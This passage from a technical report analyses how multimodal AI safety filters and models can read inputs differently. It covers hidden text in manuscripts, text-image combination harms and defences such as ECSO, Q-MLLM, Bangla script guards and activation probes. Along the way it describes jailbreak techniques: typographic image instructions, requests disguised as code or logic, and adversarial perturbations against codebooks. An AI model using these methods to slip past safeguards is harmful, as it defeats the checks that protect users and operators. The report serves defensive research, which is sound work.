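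Their method draws whatever text the application supplies rather than rendering the visible page. If an extraction program has already picked up a white-on-white instruction, the method would presumably redraw it in clear black type.

Even with the right image, a filter that classifies text needs OCR, and the OCR tool and the model may read different words. Giving the same OCR transcript to both the filter and the model would remove that difference, but the model would lose the figures and layout and receive every OCR error.

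### Comparing the two versions

A service can instead keep the stored text and check it against the page. Lin recommends that journals compare the text extracted from each manuscript with OCR of the rendered page. This preserves accessibility and could have exposed the hidden instructions of 2025. It would also flag the hidden instructions that ICML and NeurIPS added, unless the organisers ran the comparison before adding them.

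Many legitimate documents also differ from their visible pages, so a rule that blocked every difference would reject a lot of ordinary work. In Li's sample of real files, 7% of Word documents contained hidden text, and 71% of presentations had speaker notes, which a slide show does not display. Liu and Ming's scanner flagged 6.8% of academic papers for incomplete font information. They inspected 30 of these by hand and found that all were harmless and most were produced by the typesetting system TeX.

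Li's tool, Prism, reduces this problem for Office files by working out the visible text from the format's specification. It applies the rules for hidden text, footers and number formats in about half a millisecond per document. Where the specification does not define the layout, Prism renders the file with two programs and reports any differences between the results, which takes about 12 seconds. Prism corrected all five kinds of misleading document, and its checking mode flagged 5 of 193 ordinary files. Its fast step does not yet cover slide content or text in spreadsheet charts, and it missed text in half-point type.

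Using the specification to decide what counts as visible is close to LangSec's approach, though Li does not present it that way. This would be harder for PDFs, because their standard allows the stored characters to differ from the shapes on the page. Even when a PDF follows the standard, a checker also has to examine the rendered page.

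## Harm that appears only when text and picture are combined

A filter can read the typed text and the picture exactly as the model does and still pass a harmful input, because the harm may depend on the two together. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the caption "love the way you smell today", which is a compliment on a picture of roses but an insult on a picture of a skunk, even though neither the caption nor the skunk picture is offensive alone.

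| Caption | Picture of a skunk | Picture of roses |
|---|---|---|
| "Love the way you smell today" | Harmful | Harmless |
| "Skunks have a very particular smell" | Harmless | Harmless |

Suppose one filter checks the caption, another checks the picture, and a website blocks the post if either filter flags it. The website can't block the insult without also blocking at least one harmless post. Either the text filter has to flag "love the way you smell today", which also blocks the compliment with the roses, or the picture filter has to flag the skunk, which also blocks the plain remark about skunks.

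The text filter has to give a caption the same verdict whatever the picture shows. This is true even if both filters read their input perfectly, so more accurate filters would not help.

### Combining separate verdicts

The website could sort the posts in this particular table correctly by adding the two filters' scores. If the caption and the skunk each score 1, a threat scores 2 and the limit is 1.5, the website blocks the insult and the threat and passes everything else. Blocking a post only when both filters flag it would work less well, because a typed threat above a picture of roses would pass.

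Scores fail when there are two harmful pairings. Imagine a driving assistant that receives an instruction and a photograph of a mountain road.

| Instruction | Drop on the left | Drop on the right |
|---|---|---|
| "Steer left" | Harmful | Harmless |
| "Steer right" | Harmless | Harmful |

Let a and b be the scores of the two instructions, c and d the scores of the two pictures, and θ the limit. Blocking both harmful pairs requires a + c > θ and b + d > θ, so the four scores must add up to more than 2θ. Passing both harmless pairs requires a + d ≤ θ and b + c ≤ θ, so the same four scores must add up to 2θ or less. No scores can meet both requirements, so the check has to score the instruction and the picture together.

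Kiela and colleagues at Facebook AI built a dataset of memes to test the detection of hate that appears only when picture and caption are combined. Their annotators rebuilt memes from public social media groups with licensed photographs and rated them for hatefulness. For each hateful meme, they looked for a minimal change to the picture or caption that made it harmless. The finished set has 10,000 memes. In the test portion, 40% are hateful only in combination and another 40% are the harmless variants.

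Guessing would score 50% on that test. A text-only classifier reached 62.8% accuracy, and averaging its scores with those of a picture classifier raised this only to 63.2%. The best model that processed text and pictures jointly reached 69.5%, while trained annotators reached 84.7%. Hateful memes were still the hardest image category in *SingGuard*'s 2026 tests. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) deals with harm that can arise without text, when harmless pictures become toxic in combination.

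### Image synonyms in GPT-4V

OpenAI tested for this kind of harm before it released GPT-4V in 2023. It took its existing text tests on subjects such as self-harm and violence and replaced up to two words in each with "image synonyms", pictures that stand for a word. For example, a picture of a knife could replace "kill". The remaining text and the picture might each be harmless, but together they carried the original request.

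OpenAI used the same idea to make training data. GPT-4 picked out the most harmful short phrases in each example, and OpenAI replaced them with pictures from the web. People then reviewed the results and removed low-quality examples to make sure the data kept its original meaning. After training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in internal tests.

That figure covers only the harmful pairing. The system card's text gives no refusal rate for harmless sentences containing the same pictures, so the model may have learned to refuse some of those too. It also gives no rate from before the training, which makes it hard to judge how much the new data helped.

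An image synonym is easier to catch than the skunk, because a filter could in principle turn the picture back into a word and check the whole sentence. The filter would have to pick the right word, though, since a picture of a knife could also mean "cut" or just "knife". OpenAI's added OCR filter scored words in pictures separately from the typed prompt, so the two-by-two argument applies to it too.

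### When the text gives the danger away

Some earlier research found that safety training on text alone protected multimodal models about as well as training on text with images, or even better. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traced this result to the tests. In one example, the picture shows gambling and the question asks how to set up an online gambling site, so a model can refuse based on the question alone.

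Hu and colleagues use the term "visual safety information leakage" for cases where a safety judge rates a text-image pair unsafe and also rates the text unsafe without the image. They checked four existing benchmarks with Llama Guard 3 Vision as the judge. It rated between 31% and 91% of the pairs unsafe, depending on the benchmark. The share for which it also rated the text alone unsafe was lower by only a fraction of a percentage point.

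This measurement is weak evidence by itself, because Llama Guard 3 Vision did very badly on pictures of weapons in *SingGuard*'s tests, and a judge that makes little use of pictures would find leakage almost everywhere. Hu and colleagues also ran the check with GPT-4o, but their training experiment is more convincing.

The researchers built VLSBench for that experiment. It contains 2,241 pairs in six categories of harm, each combining a picture with a neutral question. GPT-4o rewrote harmful questions to remove clues to the danger and filtered out those that still revealed it, and the researchers reviewed the final pairs by hand. They then compared models given extra training on examples of safe answers, using either text alone or text and images. The table gives the percentage of safe answers on SafeBench, one of the benchmarks with leakage, and on VLSBench.

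| Model | SafeBench: no extra training / text only / text and images | VLSBench: no extra training / text only / text and images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 50.6 / 96.4 / 99.2 | 6.6 / 14.0 / 21.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 64.6 / 97.8 / 99.0 | 8.7 / 14.7 / 28.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 87.2 / 98.8 / 100 | 13.8 / 67.4 / 78.4 |

Text-only training scored 1 to 3 points lower than training with images on SafeBench and 7 to 13 points lower on VLSBench. For Qwen2-VL, it still produced about five-sixths of the improvement that training with images did. The model may have learned to recognise danger more generally, or it may just have become more cautious. VLSBench scores cannot show which happened, because every pair in the benchmark is harmful and a model that refused everything would score 100%.

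Hu and colleagues also tested 14 models without extra safety training. The 12 open models scored between 6.6% and 26.3%, GPT-4o scored 21.4%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 49.8%. Most of the safe answers were warnings rather than refusals. All of these models are old, so the scores are weak evidence about current products.

Two "not safe for work" image detectors flagged none of the pictures in VLSBench. Such detectors mainly look for sexual material, so a broader picture filter might still flag some of them. Some show things like drugs and syringes, which a strict filter might block regardless of the accompanying question.

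### Judging the pair in 2026

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts benchmarks by which parts of the input, text or picture, are safe on their own. In MM-SafetyBench the harm is usually in the picture, so a good picture filter could catch it without the text. In SIUO the text and picture are each safe and only the combination is dangerous, so filters that check them separately miss the harm.

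In *Guarding with Judgment*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested several guards, including their own, JudiAct, on both kinds of benchmark. They placed each guard in front of the same model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and scored the answers a user would receive. On SIUO, answers had to be both safe and useful. MSSBench pairs the same request with safe and unsafe scenes and weights both equally.

| Guard | VLSBench (%) | SIUO (%) | MSSBench (%) |
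|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 47.3 | 57.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 59.6 | 41.9 | 59.0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 72.6 | 38.9 | 57.9 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 99.96 | 18.6 | 62.1 |
| JudiAct | 67.3 | 43.7 | 64.7 |

GuardReasoner-Omni's results show the danger of testing a guard only on harmful pairs. It looked almost perfect on VLSBench, but it cut the share of safe and useful answers on SIUO by more than half. Every guard in the table lowered the SIUO score. The comparison somewhat favours JudiAct, because JudiAct could have the model answer with a warning, while the other guards could only allow or refuse.

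He and colleagues also built the two-by-two table directly into their benchmark. Each "quartet" crosses two images with two requests. In one, the images show parts of a lifting sling, one of them frayed, and the user wants either to lift a load or to use the sling in a lesson with no load. Only the frayed part and the lifting request create a risk in combination. If fᵢⱼ is 1 when image i and request j are risky together and 0 otherwise, then

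Δ = (f₀₀ − f₀₁) − (f₁₀ − f₁₁)

Δ is zero when changing the request has the same effect on the risk for both images. For the sling, Δ = (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. The steering table gives Δ = (1 − 0) − (0 − 1) = 2.

In the 60 quartets where Δ was not zero, JudiAct labelled all four combinations correctly 19 times. Two general models without its training, Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B, never did. This standard is demanding, because a guard that labelled each combination correctly 75% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right in about 32% of quartets, roughly JudiAct's rate. People find these judgements difficult too. Two annotators initially agreed on 84.8% of risk labels across the dataset, which by the same calculation would give full agreement on about half of the quartets.

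Most errors seem to occur after the model has recognised what is in the picture. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) tested three models on 60 pairs of images. The models answered a question about the visible content correctly for 48 to 51 pairs, but gave the right safety verdict for only 15 to 28. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe image to be safe, it had answered the content question correctly. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) similarly found that models reliably interpreted the image and the caption but failed to infer the harm from the two together.

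Part of this failure may be easy to repair. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, the models scored an unsafe input as more dangerous than a safe one about 80% of the time, even though many scores fell on the wrong side of the cut-off. A builder could try moving the cut-off before training a new filter, though this would cause some false alarms.

A filter that receives both the text and the picture can also fail if it judges only their overall impression. *COMIC* (2026) describes cases where the harmful content occupies a small part of an otherwise harmless picture, and the prompt is incomplete until the model works out what it refers to. The proposed defence works out that reference first, then checks the completed request. This is close to full recognition before processing, though that comparison is this report's inference.

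### What OpenAI checks now

Checking the output avoids the problem when the output contains the whole combination. If a model edits an uploaded photograph, a filter can judge the finished picture without the prompt. But a text answer doesn't include the uploaded photograph. In an example from He and colleagues, a user asks where the lift is and attaches a photograph showing fire and smoke. Directions to the lift would look harmless to an output filter that did not also receive the photograph.

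OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how often a check on the prompt and a check on the finished picture caught forbidden images. In its standard mode, the model made 685 such images from prompts designed to produce them. The picture check caught 87.3%, the prompt check caught 77.2%, and at least one of them caught 96.1%. Letting either check block an image therefore stops more forbidden images than using one check alone, but the card doesn't report how often the combination raises false alarms.

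OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* adds a "combined analysis of input images and prompts", aimed at malicious edits, to the list of safeguards. This may partly be a clearer description of what OpenAI already did, since the earlier version's monitor also checked both text and image inputs.

OpenAI tests its chat models on disallowed requests that combine text and images. Without its external safeguards, GPT-5.5 Instant avoided unsafe answers in 96.9% to 99.0% of cases, depending on the category, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra generally did better on the same family of tests than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Neither card reports how often the text alone reveals the danger, so these results do not show how well the models would do on pairs like those in SIUO.

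### Is this a LangSec problem?

The LangSec literature does not appear to discuss this case, so whether it is a LangSec problem has to be inferred from work on ordinary formats. The argument against calling it one is that no parser is wrong. The text filter and the model read the same caption, and the picture filter and the model recognise the same skunk. Better parsing would not change the result, and Sassaman and colleagues' theory does not cover disagreements that remain after correct decoding.

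Besides parser differentials, LangSec covers a second common pattern behind input-handling bugs, which *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, calls insufficient recognition. In this pattern, the checking code cannot validate what the program assumes about its input. Two filters fit this description well when one receives only the text of a request and the other only the picture.

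Length fields are the closest precedent for harm that appears only in combination. In a toy format where a digit gives the number of letters that follow, 2ab and 3abc are valid, while 3ab and 2abc are not. As in the steering table, each part is acceptable by itself and validity depends only on how the parts are paired, so separate checks on the digit and the letters must fail.

Mistakes with length fields can be serious. In *Parsers*, a keynote at the LangSec workshop, Wallach (2025) cites Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL. A server relied on the length stated in a message, so if the real message was shorter, the server could send back private data from its memory. *A Language-theoretic View on Network Protocols* (2016) formally treats length fields and comparisons between fields as a separate topic. *LangSec*, a set of lecture slides from the Technical University of Munich,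 warns that length fields can easily put a protocol in the more complex classes of grammar, where many questions have no general algorithm.

This precedent implies that a check needs access to every field that affects the meaning, in line with Hansen and Patterson's advice. A text filter that never receives the picture fails this requirement, even if another filter reads the picture. When the filters are separate, harm that depends on the combination is therefore a LangSec problem, and the remedy is to give one check both the text and the picture.

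The opposing argument is right about the errors that remain afterwards. A recogniser for the toy format can count the letters and determine the answer with certainty. At GitLab, where one header changed the meaning of a request, the application's code also determined the correct interpretation. No grammar or source code determines whether a caption is insulting, and trained annotators often disagree. When a joint filter reads both inputs correctly and still passes the skunk example, it has misclassified the combination, and LangSec does not address that kind of error.

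LangSec's preference for simple input languages suggests making the judgement easier by limiting the text users can enter. An app that reads receipts could offer five fixed questions instead of a text box. Its builder would then only need to decide which pictures are acceptable for each question, and could test the five cases separately. A general-purpose assistant cannot restrict its users this way, so its filter has to judge combinations of text and picture that nobody has tested.

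## Rewriting the input so that check and model read the same thing

A builder who cannot restrict what users send can still rewrite it before anything else reads it, as the traffic normaliser did with packets. Several AI defences do something similar with pictures and text. None of the papers describing them mentions LangSec, so the comparison with normalisers is an inference.

Whether rewriting an input closes the gap between check and model depends on whether the model receives the rewritten version or the original. Suppose the rewriting step turns pictures into captions. Two photographs might both become "a man holds up a sign", even though only one sign has instructions written on it. If the check and the model both read only the caption, the instructions never reach the model. If the check reads the caption but the model receives the photograph, both photographs get the same result from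 the check, and the model may follow the instructions in one of them.

Rewriting the input closes a gap between the check and the model only if the model receives the rewritten form alone. If that form is a caption, the check and the model could still interpret it differently, but they could no longer differ over details it leaves out.

### Replacing a picture with a caption

Developers often build a multimodal model on a language model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests in text. In *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024), Gou, Chen and colleagues found that adding a picture could stop these refusals. They used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful questions, each paired with a harmless picture not needed to answer it. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time with the pictures, while all five models in the study did so nearly 100% of the time without them.

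The models were also good at recognising harmful answers that they had already written. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly classified more than 95% of a sample of 1,000 of its own answers, half of them harmful. The defence that Gou and colleagues built on these two findings, ECSO (short for "Eyes Closed, Safety On"), needs no extra training and has four steps:

1. The model answers the user's question with the picture, as usual.
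2. The same model judges whether its answer is harmful. If it finds no harm, the user receives the answer.
3. Otherwise ECSO withholds the answer and asks the model to describe the picture with the user's question in mind.
4. The model answers again from the question and the description, without the picture. The prompt tells it to answer in a harmless and ethical way.

ECSO relies on the model's own refusals, so it is not a safety filter in the sense used here. Its third step, the normaliser, puts the content of the picture into text, where those refusals work better.

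The main results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are gains in the harmless rate of 37.6 percentage points on MM-SafetyBench and 71.3 on VLSafe. The harmless rate is the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmless, and people verified its judgements. The MM-SafetyBench figure is for generated pictures with a harmful phrase written underneath. It covers only eight of the benchmark's 13 categories, because even text-only models did poorly on the other five.

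The table compares ECSO with a version that kept the picture in the last step, next to the description.

| Test | No defence | ECSO | ECSO with the picture kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench, pictures with text | 48.8% | 86.4% | 72.1% |
| VLSafe | 20.5% | 91.8% | 85.6% |

Some of these figures come from arithmetic on the published ones. The paper gives an average of 32.1% for MM-SafetyBench without a defence, but the eight category scores average 48.8%, which also fits the reported gain.

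Most of the safety gain that Gou and colleagues report came from giving the model a second attempt with a description and a safety instruction, although they conclude that removing the picture is the key to safer answers. Keeping the picture reduced the gain by about 14 of the 37.6 points on MM-SafetyBench and 6 of the 71.3 points on VLSafe. Removing it mattered more on MM-SafetyBench, where the harm is usually in the picture. In the category of illegal activity, keeping it lowered the harmless rate by 26.8 points.

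A traffic normaliser rewrites everything that passes through it, but ECSO rewrites a picture only after the model has flagged its own answer. If the model misses the harm in step 2, the user receives an answer based on the original picture. The advantage is that ordinary requests usually keep their pictures. On three benchmarks of harmless questions, the five models flagged between 0% and 4.6% of their answers.

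### Later tests of ECSO

ECSO helps less on newer models that already refuse more. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports tests of ECSO against FigStep, an attack that puts harmful instructions into a picture as text. ECSO reduced the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 18.5% on Qwen3-VL-2B, but only from 15.0% to 14.0% on the larger Qwen3-VL-8B. It also lowered both models' scores on a measure of usefulness by 2.4 points.

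*Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of typed requests disguised as computer code or formal logic. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, requests disguised as code succeeded 83% of the time with or without ECSO. With an unrelated picture attached, ECSO cut the success rate to 10%, and with a blank white picture, to 14%. Without ECSO, adding a picture made almost no difference.

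The researchers explain that ECSO runs its second look only when the input includes a picture. A blank picture contains nothing to describe, so the improvement must have come from the second look itself, which agrees with the figures in the table. The lesson for builders is to run such a check on every request, whichever channels it uses.

Attaching a picture to every request is not a practical alternative, because it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate for harmless requests from 11% to 78%. Attaching one only when a detector recognised a disguised request brought that rate back to 11%. But the detector caught only 12% to 16% of the requests written as formal logic, so most of those reached the model without the added protection.

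Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks designed to get past the second look. These weakened the protection but did not remove it. They present their finding as an observation about how such defences behave and do not claim it is a robust defence.

### What a caption leaves out

A caption keeps only part of what a picture shows. To limit this loss, ECSO includes the user's question in the prompt for the description. In one example, the user asked whether a grey elephant was in front of a brown one. A description written for that question gave their positions, and the model answered correctly. A general caption described the grey elephant's circus trick, did not mention the brown elephant, and led to a wrong answer.

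*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information about an image general captions lose. Models described 657 images, and a text-only model then used only the descriptions to answer 33,027 multiple-choice questions about the images. GPT-5 answered nearly 98% of the questions correctly when it saw the images, and accuracy fell by about 9 points when the text-only model answered from GPT-5's captions. The loss was 9.2 to 16.4 points for strong proprietary models and about 11 to 32.4 points for open ones. It was smallest for shopping pages and largest for the kinds of scenes robots work in.

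Increasing the average caption length from 317 to 471 words improved results by only 0.35 points. ECSO's descriptions should keep more of the information relevant to the question, since the model knows the question when it writes them, but Yang and colleagues did not test captions of that kind.

Captions can omit small details that are needed to answer a question. *Read Before You Use* (2026) describes a test with 245 stored images that each contained enough information to answer a question. When captions replaced the images, only 60.8% or 67.3% of the captions still contained enough, depending on which model wrote them. In one case, the captions didn't mention that some dates on a whiteboard were crossed out.

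These losses make the model less useful, but they do not create an interpretation mismatch if the check and the model both read only the caption. They can still be dangerous. In the earlier example, a user asks where the lift is and attaches a photograph of fire and smoke. A caption might describe the corridor and omit the smoke, especially if the captioning model focuses on the lift. The check and the model would then both treat the request as ordinary, and the model would direct the user to a lift in a burning building.

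### A finite codebook for pictures

Another way to rewrite a picture is to restrict the numbers that represent it. Vector quantisation replaces each list of numbers with the nearest entry in a fixed set called a codebook. If h is the original list and e₁, e₂ and so on are the entries, the nearest entry is the eᵢ with the smallest squared distance |h − eᵢ|².

The table shows what happens to four inputs with a codebook of three entries, A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0) and C = (0, 4).

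| Input | Squared distance to A | To B | To C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 10 | 10 | A = (0, 0) |
| (1.2, 0.9) | 2.25 | 8.65 | 11.05 | A = (0, 0) |
| (1.9, 0) | 3.61 | 4.41 | 19.61 | A = (0, 0) |
| (2.1, 0) | 4.41 | 3.61 | 20.41 | B = (4, 0) |

Quantisation erases most small changes but magnifies the few that cross a boundary. The first two inputs differ slightly, and both become A. The last two are also close together, but they lie on either side of the boundary between A and B, so a difference of 0.2 becomes a difference of 4.

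*Q-MLLM*, a paper by Zhao, Li and colleagues at the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, applies this method at two levels. Its vision encoder produces one list of numbers for each of a picture's 576 patches and another for the whole picture. Q-MLLM replaces each patch's list with the nearest of 16,000 entries, and the language model receives only these replacements. Q-MLLM also replaces the whole picture's list with the nearest of 128 entries and uses the result for a safety check.

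To set up the check, the researchers took 50 images from each of seven harmful categories, such as guns and bloody scenes, along with 500 neutral images. They marked an entry as harmful if more than 60% of the images assigned to it belonged to a single harmful category. When a user's image is assigned to a marked entry, Q-MLLM refuses the request before the language model runs.

The table compares the 7-billion-parameter version to LLaVA-1.5 alone and to LLaVA-1.5 with ECSO. The first two rows show how often each system avoided a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4o. "Jailbreak pictures" includes pictures with small calculated changes and pictures that display harmful text or scenes.

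| Measure | LLaVA-1.5 | With ECSO | Q-MLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak pictures, average of six tests | 49.5% | 79.7% | 98.4% |
| Pictures from the seven harmful categories | 1.0% | 52.8% | 75.9% |
| Neutral pictures wrongly flagged | 0% | 10.7% | 3.6% |

The abstract describes the defence against jailbreaks as perfect except for one arguable case, but the detailed results are more mixed. Q-MLLM stopped every example of one attack based on small changes and 97.5% of another. It stopped about 96.5% of the attacks that put harmful content directly into the picture. It refused all the harmful prompts from those last tests when they came without pictures, so some harmful content must have survived quantisation.

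Ordinary accuracy fell moderately. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, the average F1 score fell from 83.3 for LLaVA-1.5 to 78.9 for Q-MLLM. On the general benchmark MM-Vet, the score fell from 29.2 to 27.9, and its text-reading subscore fell from 21.2 to 19.4. Q-MLLM did better on science questions, scoring 66.2% against 61.2%. The two systems use different language models, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of quantisation. Further training on better data removed most of the losses. Answers took about 5% longer.

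Q-MLLM also requires retraining the language model to work with the codebook, so a builder who uses another company's model could not add it in front of that model.

### Does a codebook stop small changes?

Zhao and colleagues argue that quantisation defeats attackers who calculate how each pixel affects the answer, because the jump between entries interrupts the calculation. They did not test attacks that search by trial and error, and they offer no guarantee against them.

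*On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a codebook is enough. The paper tests other systems that convert pictures into codebook entries, using attacks that approximate the calculation across the jump. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. The average accuracy of one system, UniTok, on three image-classification tests fell from 84.1% to 0%. A multimodal model built on UniTok fell from 66.9% to 6.4% on questions about pictures.

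In one version, training UniTok to resist such changes raised the multimodal model's accuracy under attack from 6.4% to 39.4%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 66.9% to 59.1%.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not test Q-MLLM, and making a model misread a picture differs from making it answer a harmful request. Their results still contradict the general claim that a finite codebook blocks this kind of attack. Q-MLLM's score of 100% is good evidence about the attack Zhao and colleagues tried, but weak evidence about attacks designed around the codebook.

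### A finite alphabet is not a grammar

LangSec advises designers to keep the input language as small as the task allows. Q-MLLM partly follows this advice, since it gives a sender much less control over the numbers that reach the language model. But the language of balanced braces is checkable because a rule rejects }{, not because its alphabet has only two symbols. Q-MLLM has no such rule. Its language model accepts any sequence of 576 entries from an alphabet of 16,000, and nothing defines which sequences are safe. Digital pictures already had a finite alphabet, because each colour value is one of 256.

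The 128 whole-picture entries are closer to being a recogniser, because a builder could examine them one by one. But each entry's harmful or neutral label reflects the majority of a small sample, and different kinds of picture can share an entry. In the paper's tests, 34.7% of bloody pictures were matched to entries labelled neutral.

The check also receives much less information than the model. Its input is one choice among 128 entries, which carries 7 bits, while the language model receives 576 choices among 16,000 entries, or roughly 8,000 bits. Two pictures can therefore give the check the same input and the model very different inputs, so Q-MLLM does not meet the condition for closing a gap. To meet it, the check would have to use the patch entries, but then there would be too many possible inputs to list and label in advance.

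### One request in several scripts

Typed text can also take many forms. People write Bangla, for example, in its own script, in Latin letters, and mixed with English. A filter may recognise a harmful request in one form and miss it in another.

Hassan and Hossain (2026), in *BanglaVeilGuard*, describe a small guard that builds four fixed views of each prompt:

- a cleaned version without invisible characters or irregular spacing
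- a version with Bangla hints for common words in Latin letters
- a version that marks where the script changes
- a version that standardises frequent misspellings and colloquial spellings

A classifier reads these views together with the original prompt. If it labels the prompt unsafe or its uncertainty is too high, the guard returns a fixed reply without calling the model.

The guard caught 88.5% of unsafe prompts in a test of 354 prompts, compared with 55.2% for Qwen3Guard, a general-purpose guard. But with the guard in front of Claude Opus 4.8, 73.3% of acceptable prompts in regional dialects were refused, while the model alone refused none of them. The paper also reports that the guard cut successful attacks on this model from 93.8% to 6.3%. The 93.8% figure is doubtful because the scoring program counted any answer without a familiar refusal phrase as a successful attack, and a length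 limit may have cut some refusals short.

When the guard allows a prompt, the model receives the original rather than one of the rewritten views. The guard therefore uses those views to check the prompt more carefully, not to normalise the model's input. This preserves the user's wording, but the guard and the model may still interpret it differently.

Hassan and Hossain also propose counting how often the verdict changes when the same request appears in different forms. This is a practical form of differential testing that gives one guard several versions of a request, whereas PickleFuzzer gave several programs the same file. If the versions have the same meaning but get different verdicts, at least one verdict is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing the correct label. Hassan and Hossain define the count but report no figure for it.

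*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison. It puts 2,049 test prompts into three forms and reports the percentage of unsafe prompts that each system labelled safe.

| System | Bangla script | Mixed with another language | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six language models, average | 47.0 | 49.1 | 63.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 |
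| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 |
| BanglaShield | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The researchers trained their own guard, BanglaShield, on all three forms. Its training and test prompts came from the same sources, so it would probably do worse on prompts from other sources.

Percentages like these don't show how many individual verdicts changed. Llama Guard 3's rate differs by only 5.5 points between Bangla script and Latin letters, but if it passed mostly different prompts in each form, its verdict could have changed on up to 90.9% of the prompts. A builder has to compare the verdicts prompt by prompt to find the actual number.

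*'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) reports that verdicts on Urdu were more stable when the text was written in Latin letters than in Urdu's usual script, so Latin letters are not the weak point in every language. The evidence comes from only one dataset for each form.

A change of verdict also matters less if the model behind the guard cannot understand the version of the prompt that the guard lets through. Command A+ labelled 87.8% of unsafe prompts in Latin letters as safe, but it rarely complied with the harmful ones. Kabir and colleagues suspect that it did not understand them, because it also failed to give useful answers to merely offensive prompts. That protection could disappear if a developer switches to a model that reads Bangla better.

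The same idea can work while a system is running. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) describes JailGuard, a defence that creates variants of a text or image input and treats inconsistent answers as a sign of attack. Neither approach detects mistakes that stay the same across every version. Llama Guard 3 let through more than half of the unsafe prompts in all three forms, and a guard that let through the same half each time would have a perfect score for consistency.

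## Checks that read the model's internal representation

Patterson's Dejector avoided a mismatch by using the database's own grammar. The nearest equivalent for a multimodal model is a check that reads what the model has computed from the text and the picture. Such a check has no OCR tool, resizer or vision encoder of its own, so up to the point where it reads, it cannot differ from the model over which channels to include, how to shrink a picture or which letters a smudged sign contains. By inference, this repair is the closest to LangSec's requirement that components interpret their input identically.

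### From activations to a verdict

A language model processes its input in layers. At every layer it holds a list of activations for each token, whether from text or from a picture. Each layer adds its results to the list it received, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Later tokens draw on information from earlier ones, so the list at the last token of a prompt can reflect both the picture and the question.

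A linear probe turns such a list into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Training on labelled examples sets w and b. Suppose w = (1.2, 0.4, −2) and b = −0.5. For an input with activations (2, −1, 0.5), the sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives p ≈ 0.62. For an input with activations (0.5, 1, 1), the sum is −1.5, which gives p ≈ 0.18. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would block the first input and pass the second.

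Real probes are longer but still tiny compared with the model. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) compared two kinds of probe on a 7-billion-parameter model. A probe that read one layer at the last token had 3,584 weights, and one that read every layer at every token had 100,352.

### HiddenDetect

Traces of a refusal can appear in a model's activations before it generates any text. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, used these traces to detect harmful requests without training a probe. They collected words that are common in refusals, such as "sorry", "unfortunately" and "illegal". A language model's last step converts activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. HiddenDetect applies that step to the activations at each layer and measures how well the scores match a list with a 1 for each refusal word and a 0 for everything else.

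The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. For a four-word vocabulary of "sorry", "illegal", "cake" and "sure", the refusal list is (1, 1, 0, 0). Scores of (3, 1, 0, 0) have a similarity to it of 4 / (√10 × √2) ≈ 0.89, and scores of (0, 1, 3, 0) have one of about 0.22.

HiddenDetect uses six safe and six unsafe prompts to find the layers that respond most differently to the two kinds. In LLaVA-1.6 7B, these are layers 16 to 29. To check a new prompt, it combines the similarities across these layers into one score and flags the prompt if the score passes a threshold.

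The table reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing would give 0.5. XSTest and FigTxt contain typed prompts, while the other two sets consist mainly of prompts with pictures. The last column shows the average for GradSafe, the best of the rival methods.

| Model | XSTest | FigTxt | MM-SafetyBench | FigImg | Average | GradSafe |
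|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 | 0.922 | 0.798 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 | 0.903 | 0.776 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 | 0.826 | 0.721 |

The image scores may overstate how well the method works. The safe examples came from MM-Vet, a general benchmark, and the attacks came from other collections that looked different, so a detector could score well by telling the collections apart. Wu and Wei found a related weakness in text, where many public safety datasets were so easy that probes trained on 32 labelled examples came near the top score.

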